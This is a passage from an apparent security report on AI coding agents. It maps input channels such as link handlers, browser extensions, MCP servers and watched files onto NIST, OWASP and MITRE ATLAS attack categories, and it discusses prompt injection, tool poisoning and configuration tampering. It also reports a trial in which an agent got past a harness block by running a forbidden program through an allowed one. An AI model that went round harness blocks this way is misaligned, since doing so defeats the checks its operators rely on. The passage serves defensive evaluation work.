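Input channels could be harder to list than mechanisms. A vendor has a commercial reason to advertise a sandbox but less reason to document every place its product reads settings from. Vulnerability records can fill some gaps, since they often describe routes that the documentation omits. Zhu and colleagues used these records to find products but based their ratings on documentation, command-line material and source code. The records are also incomplete, since Cursor released a fix without an advisory in July 2026.

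Customers also can't always fill the gaps by watching the product run. Anthropic reports that Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides the code inside it from a company's security monitoring software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Guidance from NIST, OWASP and MITRE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised its planned guidance by type of system, not by integration point. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports a plan for "overlays", which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and secure software development.

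In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that existing security practices still matter but need adapting for agents. Respondents' requests to the government included implementation guidance. The report's abstract does not mention link handlers, browser extensions, MCP servers or watched files. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific overlay and standardised evaluation among the most common requests.

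OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten major risks for agents in December 2025. Its categories mostly describe what goes wrong, such as an attacker changing the agent's goal or an agent misusing a legitimate tool. OWASP (2025) names MCP in its category for supply-chain weaknesses. The definition of that category in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also includes compromised plugins, which could cover a browser extension.

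Similarly, in a submission on agent security, Anthropic names prompt injection, memory poisoning and the tool supply chain as attack surfaces it studies.

MITRE maintains the most detailed catalogue of the three organisations. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them by the adversary's goal, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Several entries come close to the four integration points:

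- MITRE's *Malicious Link* covers attacks in which a user clicks a link that leads to code execution. Its example for agents is one that accepts connections from any website.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Clickbait* covers web content designed to make an AI browser take an unintended action. It does not mention extensions.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with an agent's tools and explicitly includes tools that the agent reaches through MCP.
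- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers hostile content placed where one of the agent's tools will retrieve it.
- MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's settings files, which can affect every agent that shares them.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) adds an entry called "Activation Triggers" that belongs to a group of techniques for discovering how an agent is configured. It covers how an attacker learns what triggers an agent, rather than how the attacker triggers it. The name could also describe an input channel such as a file watcher.

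### Four integration points in the published categories

Suppose a developer's coding agent has a link handler, a browser extension, an MCP server for the developer's calendar, and a watcher that runs a command when the project's `.env` file changes. The table shows the published definition that most closely matches each one.

| Integration point | Resource the adversary controls | Boundary crossed | Closest ATLAS entry | Closest OWASP category |
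|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link handler | Direct user input, although a stranger may have written it | User and agent for a prompt; no clear place for a command | Malicious Link | Unexpected code execution, in part |
| Browser extension | External services for the pages it reads; no clear place for the extension itself | Outside content and agent for pages; supply chain for the extension | AI Agent Clickbait for pages; no clear place for the extension | Supply chain, if an extension counts as a plugin |
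| MCP server | Tool interfaces | Agent and tools; supply chain | AI Agent Tool Poisoning for the server; AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning for invitations | Supply chain |
| Watched file | Repository artifacts | Tool and computer, in part | No clear place; Activation Triggers is closest | Unexpected code execution, in part |

Only the MCP server fits clearly in every column. The watched file fits worst because most of the categories are for cases where an agent reads something or takes an action, whereas a watcher's command runs without the model. OWASP's category for unexpected code execution is about agents that generate or run unsafe commands, so the watched file fits there only loosely.

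Evaluators can separate the four channels by user consent, but not by phase, since each is introduced at deployment and stays in use during operation. For example, text in a Claude Code link could take effect before the user pressed Enter, while a file watcher may rely on consent the user gave long before the latest file change.

Input channels in the same category can also need separate tests. Cursor's installation links and OpenClaw's local listener both fit *Malicious Link*. In Cursor, the operating system passed the link to an application, which showed a dialog, whereas in OpenClaw, a web page connected to a program that was already running. An evaluator who tested only one and marked *Malicious Link* as covered would have no evidence about the other.

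The uneven fit probably reflects how people built the categories. Acharya and Gupta, for example, collected attacks from 12 papers on MCP security and four broader surveys, and grouped them. A list made this way will tend to have the same gaps as the research it draws on, so it is a poor way to find channels that researchers have neglected.

Starting from real incidents partly avoids this problem. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and sorts them by the part of the harness that could have prevented or limited the harm, though some are failures with no attacker, such as a legal brief containing court cases that a model had invented. MITRE investigated four OpenClaw incidents from a ten-day period and identified seven new techniques. But an incident list can't include a channel that nobody has yet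 used or reported.

### Limits of a list, and some replies

A list goes out of date when a product or protocol changes. Acharya and Gupta's initialisation phase, for example, does not exist in the July 2026 version of MCP.

One option is to publish dated versions. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. A product can still change several times between releases. Zhu and colleagues want vendors to publish version-specific descriptions of whether each security mechanism exists, whether it is on by default, how to change it and which inputs or operations it covers. They also suggest that products display the settings in force, which would help customers who have changed the defaults.

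Combinations are harder to deal with. Ten MCP servers form 45 pairs, and a user could install them in 1,023 combinations, before choosing settings. Channels can also control one another. According to Elastic's documentation for the security alert *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, settings files for tools such as Cursor and Claude determine which MCP servers, plugins and extensions load. A change to one file could therefore make the rest of a list of channels wrong.

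Evaluators can test a sample instead of every combination, but the results depend on how they choose the sample. Zhu and colleagues chose their six harnesses from the open-source products with at most one of the ten mechanisms absent or unknown. This made the experiment practical but favoured products with many documented protections, so the attack success rates for these six are not estimates for the other 34 products.

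Evaluators could also choose using ATLAS, which rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised and lets users filter by rating. Starting with attacks that have already happened is sensible when time is short, but it would leave newly added integration points until last.

The maturity ratings show whether an attack has moved beyond theory, but not how often it would succeed against a particular product or how much damage it would do. A product with many channels may also be safer than one with few, if the first strictly limits what any input can cause and the second has a link that can install a program.

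Publishing a complete list could help attackers too. ATLAS lists searching for published vulnerability research as a technique adversaries use, and warns that papers written to be reproducible can serve as instructions. Anthropic had a related problem after its February phishing exercise. Staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

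The danger depends largely on how much detail is published. Attackers can learn that a product accepts links from a browser by installing it, but a published working attack saves them most of the effort. Vendors can also test sensitive routes privately. Zhu and colleagues recommend that vendors look for other ways to reach each protected operation, and repeat the checks after changing permissions or how the harness directs tool calls. In one of their trials, a harness blocked a program, but the agent ran it through another program that was allowed.

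Vendors have source code and internal designs that outsiders lack, but they can still miss channels in their own products. Anthropic, for instance, learned from outside reports about the Claude Code weaknesses that preceded the trust prompt.
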